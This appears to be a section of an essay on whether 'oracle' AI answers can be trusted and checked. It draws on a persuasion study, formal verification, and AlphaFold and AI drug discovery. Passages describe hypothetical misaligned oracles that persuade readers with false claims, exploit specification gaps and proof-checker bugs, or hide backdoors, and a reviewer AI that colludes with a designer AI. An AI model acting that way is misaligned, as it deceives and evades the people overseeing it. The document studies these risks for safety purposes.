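The claim that an AI could talk its way past any guard is about systems far more capable than today's, but researchers can measure whether current AIs persuade people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

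In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned each of them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed something unrelated. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters from world championships, who prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes of £1,000.

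In the first two experiments, the AIs moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than the unrelated conversation did. The debaters did worse, even those given a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. The researchers also tested AIs that had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
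|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

Professional canvassers from a British fundraising company finished 5.9 points behind the AI in the third experiment. In the fourth, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, for which the company had raised money for years. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

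These results show that AIs can be more persuasive than human experts. But their advantage came largely from how much they wrote and how fast. When they had to write like the debaters, they did no better than coached debaters. Nothing in the comparison suggests that the AIs had found arguments that people are unusually unable to resist.

These results are far from showing that a text could overpower any reader. Such a text would have to work on almost everyone, including people who expected a trick, and make them do something they would normally refuse to do. An average change of 14 points could mean that many people changed a little and others not at all. The participants had volunteered for an online survey, and the only action the researchers measured cost them at most £1.

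The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AIs' effect on opinions in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. An oracle's readers could therefore reduce the danger by waiting before they act, though a team racing to complete a pivotal act might not be able to wait months.

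The experiment could understate the danger for other reasons. The AIs had a few minutes with strangers, whereas an oracle might advise the same small group for years and learn how each member thinks. Future AIs may also persuade in ways that these could not.

The most worrying result for oracles is that participants hardly noticed when a persuader made false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who rely on careful reading to catch an oracle's false claims would need to do much better. They could take more time and consult other sources, which participants had little reason to do in a short chat about policy.

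The restricted AI also moved opinions by roughly ten points while writing only about 55 words at a time, so keeping messages moderately short is not enough to prevent persuasion. But an AI writing 55 words has vastly more possible messages to choose from than one picking from a list of eight answers, so the experiment did not test a limit as strict as a low-bandwidth oracle's.

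## Can people check a design they could not have produced?

People who want an oracle to design something as complex as an engine have to accept a long answer and check it afterwards. In items 28 to 30 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't check such an answer well enough when they need it to save the world.

An AI smarter than people in some field considers options that never occur to them, so they can't review everything it considered. Its answer also takes effect in a world that people only partly understand, so they can't tell from the answer alone whether the consequences will be good. And a pivotal act that people can't already carry out must depend on something the AI worked out and they did not. Yudkowsky concludes that no answer is both pivotal and safe to use after a human check. He treats the hope for such an answer as another version of the hope for a weak pivotal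 act.

He adds that people can foresee every effect of an AI's proposal only if the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. They could not do this even with a proposal from an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

In item 36, Yudkowsky uses an air conditioner to illustrate the problem. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the complete design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws that nobody knew then. His main concern is the human mind, which people also understand poorly. A superintelligence could exploit some regularity of human psychology in its readers, and they might see its whole strategy without understanding why it would work on them.

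But if a thirteenth-century craftsman managed to build the machine, he could check that it cools without knowing any physics. He could hold his hand in front of it and feel the cold air.

The craftsman would find it harder to check that the machine is safe. Some early refrigerators ran on poisonous gases that killed families when they leaked. He might discover the danger by leaving a caged bird beside the machine overnight. Later refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons, which are much safer to breathe but damage the ozone layer. Chemists first warned of this damage in 1974, after more than forty years of use, and no test in a workshop would have revealed it.

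The claim that a machine cools the air is about one effect, while the claim that it does no serious harm is about all of its effects. Yudkowsky is right that people can't foresee all the effects of an advanced design, but his conclusion follows only if they must foresee each one to know that the design is safe enough.

People can sometimes rule out a danger without checking or understanding the design. For example, a one-kilogram device with no nuclear material in it can't flatten a city, because chemical reactions release far too little energy. But this limit doesn't hold for a machine that copies itself, since it can take energy and material from its surroundings. Simple limits like this are therefore least likely to help with the most powerful designs.

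### Why checking can be easier than finding

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a standard example: someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the primes back. Confirming a proposed answer takes a split second, since schoolbook multiplication needs only about a million single-digit steps. Finding the primes is practically impossible. Trying every possible factor could take around 10^1000 divisions, and although faster methods exist, no published method would finish in a lifetime on an ordinary computer.

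The two primes are a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer. The check works however the primes were found, and even if whoever found them can't be trusted. A formal proof is also a certificate, even if no human could have thought of it.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei adds everyday examples. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, yet people can quickly see whether the site works.

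How easily people can check a design depends heavily on which property they check. The website's owner wants the photos to load and strangers to be unable to read private messages, but a few minutes of use can confirm only that the photos load.

### When checking is harder

In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check. But this is weak evidence that people can check oracles' answers in general, because NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check.

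Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. Similarly, it is easy to choose two large primes and multiply them, but someone who receives only the result may be unable to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much this matters for AI. People who delegate work don't have to judge every possible answer, because they can reject any answer they can't check. Someone who wants a program that stops can send back a confusing program and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. The person with the large number can ask for its two prime factors, which make a very hard check easy.

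Rejecting unclear answers works well against a careless author, but a hostile author would look for an answer that seems clear and is wrong. The checker would then have to examine every part of the answer, because the author needs to hide only one flaw.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests using AI to help people check AI's work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in so much code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

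The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write harmful code that looked innocent, offers some support for this. Readers can usually follow the trick once someone explains it. However, humans wrote those entries for human judges. If some flaws were too subtle for people to recognise even after an explanation, people would rarely know they had met one, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that no such flaws exist.

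Confirming one flaw also doesn't show that no others remain. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and a reviewing AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding each. It would find all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. Three reviewers that make independent mistakes would find all ten about 99 per cent of the time, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws.

Item 35 of *AGI Ruin* raises a worse possibility, that the reviewer could help the designer. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs a molecular machine and another with different goals reviews it. The designer hides code in the machine for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The reviewer sees the code and approves the design. Yudkowsky thinks such deals require AIs well above human level, so this objection applies much less to review by weaker AIs.

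### Five ways to check an answer

How far people can trust an answer depends on the kind of check it allows.

| How people check the answer | Example | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| With a certificate | A formal proof, or the factors of a number | Anything outside the property that the certificate covers |
| By running it | A chess program on an isolated computer | Rare inputs and hidden triggers |
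| By a reversible experiment | A new alloy, or a drug that a few volunteers take | Rare or delayed harm |
| By expert judgement | A draft treaty, or a research plan | Whatever the experts fail to recognise |
| Only by full use | A plan to stop every dangerous AI project at once | Anything that goes wrong only on the day |

People can check some answers in several ways. If the answer is a program, engineers can prove part of it correct, run the whole program on an isolated computer, and ask an expert to read it. People can also ask for an answer that is easier to check, such as a program that comes with a proof.

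Tests without a certificate give limited assurance. If a design never fails in *n* independent trials, people can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. A drug that causes no serious harm in 3,000 volunteers probably causes it in fewer than one patient in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million, researchers would need about three million volunteers. Even a trial that large would miss harm that appears only after it ends.

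Most answers that could together produce a transformative result allow at least one of the first three checks. For example, a laboratory can try a new battery before anyone builds a factory for it. A pivotal act is harder to test because people can't rehearse how governments and companies will react.

### What it cost to prove one program correct

A certificate is the strongest of these checks, and software engineers have tried it on real systems. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. A kernel controls everything else on the computer, so a single bug in it can compromise the whole machine.

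*seL4* describes how the team wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then a more detailed model of how it should do it, and then the program itself in C. They proved that the program can do only what the detailed model allows, and that the model can do only what the specification allows. The proof assistant Isabelle checked every step of the proofs.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never performs an unsafe operation and always finishes every request from a user's program. This is true whatever those programs do, even if they are malicious, so the team did not have to imagine each attack. Their proof is the clearest example of people ruling out a type of harm without foreseeing every effect of a design.

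The proof covers about 7,500 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long. The work took about 20 person-years, 11 for the proof of seL4 itself and the rest for tools and methods. The team expected that verifying a similar kernel would take only about 6.

That is still a lot of work for a small program. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines. If the effort per line stayed the same as in the original project, a proof for Linux would take about 80,000 person-years. The seL4 team also needed about another person-year to repair the proof after adding one feature that affected less than 5 per cent of the code.

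While proving that the C program matched the detailed model, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic analysis had caught only 16 of them.

An oracle could greatly reduce people's work by writing the proof, so that they write only the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports an AI-based system that proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. However, people had written those theorems, so the system did not have to decide what was worth proving. People who used an oracle this way would still have to decide that, and they could get it wrong.

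### Where the remaining bugs were

Every proof about a real machine starts from assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists several, including that the hardware works correctly, that about 340 lines of low-level code are right, and that other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets stay secret also leaves out timing, so a hostile program might learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. According to the page, readers should worry about these assumptions rather than the proof, because they are "much more likely to cause problems".

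Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested this with three other verified programs. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers and makes sure the copies agree even if some of the computers fail. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the central rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none.

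This is impressive because such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used programs that nobody had formally verified. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total. They warn against comparing the overall number of bugs, because the unverified programs are much larger and have many more users.

But Fonseca and colleagues did find 16 bugs around the edges of the verified programs:

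- Eleven were in the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer.
- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the tools that carry out the verification.

One server program had a valid proof, but the proof assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece. Networks often deliver a message in parts, and the server crashed when it tried to read an incomplete one.

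A specification bug caused a subtler problem. If a customer's computer sends a payment twice because of a poor connection, the bank should make the payment only once. One of the three programs had this protection, but its specification didn't require it. The researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The program's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour didn't include this protection.

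This is a specification gap, a difference between the property someone checked and the property people care about. A better proof would not have closed the gap, because the proof already established everything the specification required. An oracle with harmful goals could search for such gaps and produce a design that satisfies the specification in an unexpected way.

More recent work found the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test that ran a verified compression program on unusual inputs. According to jmason.ie (2026), which quotes the results, 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the program itself. Both bugs the test found were outside the part that the proofs cover. One was in Lean's runtime, the shared code that any program written in Lean needs to run.

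The gap between what people want and what they can specify grows as tasks become more ambitious. People can state precisely that a compression program should return the original file after compressing and unpacking it, but nobody can yet state in a formal language what it means for a medicine to be safe or for a political plan to leave people free.

### Bugs in the checkers

The checking tools can also be wrong. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, worry about computer algebra systems, which are programs that solve equations and simplify formulas. In one of their examples, a system gives the integral of *x*^*n* as

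*x*^(*n*+1) / (*n* + 1).

The formula *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1) for the integral of *x*ⁿ is right for almost every *n*, but for *n* = −1 it divides by zero, and the correct answer is the natural logarithm of *x*. Human users usually notice such exceptions, but Sarma and Hay fear that a superintelligent AI could exploit them, or that an early error could spread unnoticed through a long calculation.

They contrast these systems with theorem provers, which are designed to accept only valid steps. They suggest building algebra systems on top of theorem provers, so that the prover confirms each simplification. This would be much more reliable, but redoing all the algorithms would take an enormous amount of work.

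Theorem provers such as Lean also have bugs. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model (Lean, 2026). The bug was in Lean's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. The bug did not affect the checking method that the developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors.

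Six days later, Lean's developers fixed another bug, which did affect the recommended method. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single file could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two checkers therefore give less protection than they seem to when the author of a proof knows of a bug in each.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a screenshot in which Lean marks a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million lines. The false proof relied on a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

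These bugs give no reason to think that existing Lean proofs are wrong, and anyone can recheck the proofs after an update. The bugs matter more when the proofs come from a misaligned oracle, which would have a reason to search for them. Even Yudkowsky's provability oracle is only as trustworthy as its checker. People can reduce the risk by using several small checkers from different authors and by accepting only proofs written as plain steps, with no programs in them.

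### Flaws that nobody can find

Some harmful features may be impossible to detect even with perfect tools. Suppose an oracle delivers a program that behaves well unless it receives a secret 128-bit code. A tester who tried a billion random codes per second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of finding it.

A reader might still find the secret code written in the program. Digital signatures can prevent this, because anyone can check a signature with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The program contains the public key and misbehaves when its input carries a valid signature. Someone who reads the program can see how it checks signatures but can't work out an input that would pass.

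Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues applied this idea to trained AI models in 2022. They showed that a dishonest trainer could add a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's answers, that nobody could find by testing the model on chosen inputs. For some simple types of network, even someone who could examine every number in the model could not detect the backdoor. Both results rest on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

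The second result has not been extended to every kind of AI, and neither result means that all designs can hide such a feature. But the results are a strong reason to refuse a trained network as an oracle's answer. A readable program with a proof that it never misbehaves would be safer, because no such proof can be valid if the program has a backdoor. The proof would exclude only the misbehaviour that its specification describes, however.

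Long arguments are also hard to check. In AI debate, two AIs defend opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. This is meant to make a false claim harder to defend, because the opponent can point to the step that fails. But an argument may be so long that neither AI knows which step is wrong. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent, yet a judge who examines any single step will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

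In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different kind of debate. One AI divides its argument into steps, and its opponent only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. The first AI must then choose a step and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that step. An AI that doesn't know where its argument fails can't reliably beat honest estimates, so it gains little from hiding the flaw in a lot of detail.

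The proof assumes that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The argument with 1,000 steps fails this condition, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the probability of the whole argument from about 37 to about 90 per cent. An honest AI would have to find an argument less sensitive to such errors, and for some true answers there may not be one.

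### A plan to rely on certificates

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, is the fullest proposal for making certificates the basis of AI safety. It combines a world model, which describes how an AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the outputs meet the specification according to the model. The proof may establish only that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

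Suppose an AI designs a program to control a power grid. The world model would describe how the grid responds to changes in supply and demand, and the specification would require the voltage to stay within certain limits. People could then use the program without trusting the AI, as long as the model and the specification were right. They could inspect both, and might find them much easier to understand than the AI.

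Andrew Dickson objects that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world, so its guarantee can be no better than the model of the world it relies on. He thinks the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve biology far too complex to model precisely enough. Even with a perfect model, people would need detailed measurements of the bodies and places it describes, which they usually can't get. He doubts that AI will overcome these obstacles before it becomes dangerous.

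A model can be useful without being exact. Engineers can let it cover a wide range of possible behaviour, so that the proof holds as long as the real grid falls within that range. This is practical for a grid because people built it from parts they understand. For a human body or a government, a range wide enough to include their real behaviour would probably also include disasters, and no proof of safety would then exist. Dickson's objections are therefore much stronger against certificates for medicines or political plans than against certificates for machines and software.

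Dalrymple tried to put much of this proposal into practice at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. Part of the plan was to develop specialised AIs that would use the programme's mathematical tools.

ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AIs and expand the tools instead. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* named cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications, and ARIA now emphasises cybersecurity.

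ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, and doesn't say that Dickson's objections played a part. But software and microchips are among the easiest things to specify, and the new focus avoids most of the problems he raised. ARIA opened another call for proposals on 4 September 2026, with a deadline of 31 October, and expects to fund only a small number of projects.

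## What have AI answers delivered so far?

AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, is the closest thing to an oracle with a long record. It answers one kind of question, biologists can test its answers by experiment, and economists have had several years to study the results. Rentosertib, a drug that AI helped to design, shows how far an AI's answer can progress toward treating patients. Neither has had an effect close to the size of an industrial revolution, but both show which parts of scientific work speed up when answers become easy to get.

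### AlphaFold's answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but working out one protein's shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids and gives a confidence score for each amino acid's position.

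*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes the contest that convinced biologists of AlphaFold's accuracy. Every two years since 1994, the organisers have asked teams to predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The organisers treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached almost 60. AlphaFold 2 reached almost 90 in 2020.

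The contest checked only a sample of AlphaFold's predictions. For the rest, users have to rely mainly on the confidence score, which is a good but imperfect guide. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which an estimated 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule is attached.

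DeepMind published AlphaFold's first 365,000 predictions of protein structures in July 2021, and a year later its database covered more than 200 million proteins. DeepMind left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons, although it had released AlphaFold's code.

### What biologists did with them

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, estimate that 218,000 articles use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. They find that researchers who built on it submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than that of a comparison group of structural biologists, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind but says it kept full control of the methods.

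Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures submitted worldwide and found almost no change after July 2021. The two results are compatible, because the most productive researchers may have been the first to adopt AlphaFold, a possibility Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out. The worldwide count is therefore a better guide to the field as a whole, though nobody knows what the count would have been without AlphaFold.

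AI predictions of protein shapes have changed how experimenters work. In the most common method for determining a protein's shape, researchers fire x-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the way the x-rays scatter. This is much easier if they can start from the shape of a similar protein. Researchers used to take this shortcut about 40 percentage points more often for proteins with a known relative than for those without one. The gap has since fallen below 10 points, because a prediction can now serve as the starting shape.

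Hill and Stein looked for effects beyond structural biology in a database of about 570,000 important proteins. About 8 per cent already had an experimental structure in 2021, so AlphaFold's predictions added little to what biologists knew about them. After the release, basic research on the proteins without one grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to this group, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. Some of this research might otherwise have gone to the better-known proteins, so the figures do not measure how much biological research grew overall.

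In one example from the study, Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. A structure that AlphaFold predicted for another protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that three sperm proteins join together to form what the egg protein recognises. The team still had to test this in the laboratory, and its experiments supported the idea.

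Hill and Stein found no similar growth in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether molecules bind to each protein. This result is uncertain because the numbers vary a lot and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers citing AlphaFold are about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but that the researchers and laboratories using it show no such gain.

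Hill and Stein suggest that a protein's shape is not enough to start a drug project. Researchers first have to show that the protein matters in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. If Hill and Stein are right, more drug research may follow as biologists learn the functions of the proteins with newly predicted shapes.

### Rentosertib

AI had a larger role in developing rentosertib, because Insilico Medicine also used it to choose which protein the drug should target. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Untreated patients typically live for two to three years, and the two main approved drugs only slow the disease.

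*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project began. One program combined genetic data from patients' tissue with scientific papers, grant applications and trial records, and ranked the proteins that a drug might block. The team limited the list to kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs often target, and filtered it for novelty, which left TNIK in first place. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, using structures that other researchers had worked out by experiment.

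Chemists made the most promising molecules and tested them. The first ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. After more rounds of design and testing, the team arrived at rentosertib, which they tested in mice and rats and then in a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers. People consulted the AI repeatedly and tested its proposals, much as they might use an oracle.

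Getting from the choice of target to the choice of molecule took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time at three to five years, while Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of two and a half to four years from the start of a project. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution because the 18-month figure comes from the company. Also, nobody ran the same project without AI for comparison.

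*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's phase 2a trial, its first in patients. According to BiopharmaTrend, the trial enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China and assigned each to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

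Those results are encouraging but imprecise, since each group had only about 18 patients. IntuitionLabs' *INS018_055 Phase IIa Results* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the average gain in the 60-milligram group, so the true gain could be very small. The trial mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects. AJMC reports that the investigators asked for longer trials with more varied patients.

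Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in a phase 3 trial had taken the drug. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The lead investigator expects final approval three to four years after the trial began if all goes well, which would be in 2029 or 2030.

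AI therefore seems to have reduced the time needed to choose a target and design the molecule. It did not shorten the trials, because doctors still have to follow patients for a year to see how their lungs change over that time.

The lead investigator also said that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis". But the company reported in its own 2024 paper that earlier studies had associated TNIK with several processes that drive fibrosis, although nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. The AI picked a neglected candidate out of existing evidence, and that may still prove very valuable.

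### How much the slow steps matter

Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to human overseers, also applies to trials. If design takes 20 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the other 80 per cent remains, so the project becomes only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | New length of a ten-year project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 years | 1.25 times |
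| 50% | 5 years | 2 times |
| 80% | 2 years | 5 times |
| 90% | 1 year | 10 times |

Hill and Stein say a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Suppose a 12-year project spends its first four years finding a target and a molecule. If AI cuts those four years to 18 months, the project takes nine and a half years and is about 1.26 times as fast. Even if an oracle did that work in an afternoon, eight years of tests and trials would remain.

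These figures describe the speed of a single successful project, but AI could also help more projects succeed. Ren and colleagues note that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in phase 2, years later. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and better answers raise this to two in ten. The same number of trials would then produce twice as many drugs, even if no trial became shorter. Rentosertib can't show whether AI has this effect, because one drug is weak evidence about a success rate. When rentosertib's phase 2a results appeared in 2025, Insilico wrote that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing.

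### Who found the enzyme system?

Measuring what an AI's answer adds is even harder when people may already have known it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unfamiliar system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. It shares some features with CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

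Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They picked out 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. Although the AIs were agents, their output was close to an oracle's answer, because they found a pattern in a database and people then studied it in the laboratory.

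Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their results. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), they had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it in the process. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

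Anthropic denies this. It says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Mestre's work influenced the result. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it as part of a larger system.

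If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found something that had taken specialists years of work. But science would have gained mostly time, since Mestre's group would presumably have published its findings anyway. If Mestre's suspicion is right, even that gain came partly from his own work. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic's scientists did not publish the exact prompts they used.

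In either case, the practical value of the discovery is still unknown. Nobody has established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes, and Anthropic's report has not been peer reviewed. Even so, shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, long before biologists could finish checking the result.

### Amodei against Narayanan and Kapoor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

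Amodei writes that progress can be slow because cells and animals grow at their own pace, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits hold people back. But he expects a very intelligent AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing better experiments. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need a lot of evidence to detect any benefit.

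He has a point about trials. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Regulators can also move faster when they want to. Hill and Stein describe how the urgency of the AIDS epidemic led to the HIV drug saquinavir being approved in about six years. But a larger effect does little to help researchers find harms sooner when those harms take years to appear.

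To speed up every project tenfold, AI would have to eliminate 90 per cent of the time each one takes, as the table shows. Amodei's argument does not require this, because many more projects could run in parallel. He believes that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make them far more often. One of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists knew about for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. The delay came from a missing idea, which an oracle might have supplied.

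However, Amodei's forecast is explicitly about an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and having laboratory robots or human assistants carry them out. An oracle could recommend the same experiments, but people would have to approve and organise them all.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and that the later ones usually take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

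"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The change it expects over decades could still be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, because the industrial revolution also took decades. The paper disagrees with Amodei much more about how quickly the change will come than about whether AI will matter.

Both sides have since added to their arguments. Amodei told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI could bring "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that scientists already publish far more papers without making correspondingly more progress, and that AI could make this worse. Later in 2025, they and the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* agreed in a joint article that an AI able to do almost everything people do would not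 be a normal technology if it were developed and adopted soon.

AlphaFold gives little support to the warning about papers, since its users published only slightly more and biologists' attention moved towards neglected proteins. But its effect on drugs fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. Biologists had the answers almost immediately, yet three years later Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the proteins concerned.

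This is only weak evidence against Amodei, because AlphaFold does one task and he is forecasting what AIs with far broader abilities will do. A better test would be whether such AIs shorten the steps after design. There is no sign of that yet in the plan for rentosertib's phase 3 trial, which involves a year of treatment and several years until approval.

### Why pivotal results are a separate matter

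These cases modestly support the hope that oracles could produce a transformative result through many separate answers. AlphaFold made millions of useful predictions without being able to do anything else, and people could discard the ones that failed in the laboratory. But nobody has shown that such answers can together produce a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

These cases provide almost no evidence about whether AI answers could deliver a pivotal act. None of the answers prevented anyone from building a dangerous AI, or was meant to. AlphaFold's predictions became useful because thousands of laboratories wanted to use them, whereas a pivotal act has to succeed against developers who want to keep building dangerous AI.

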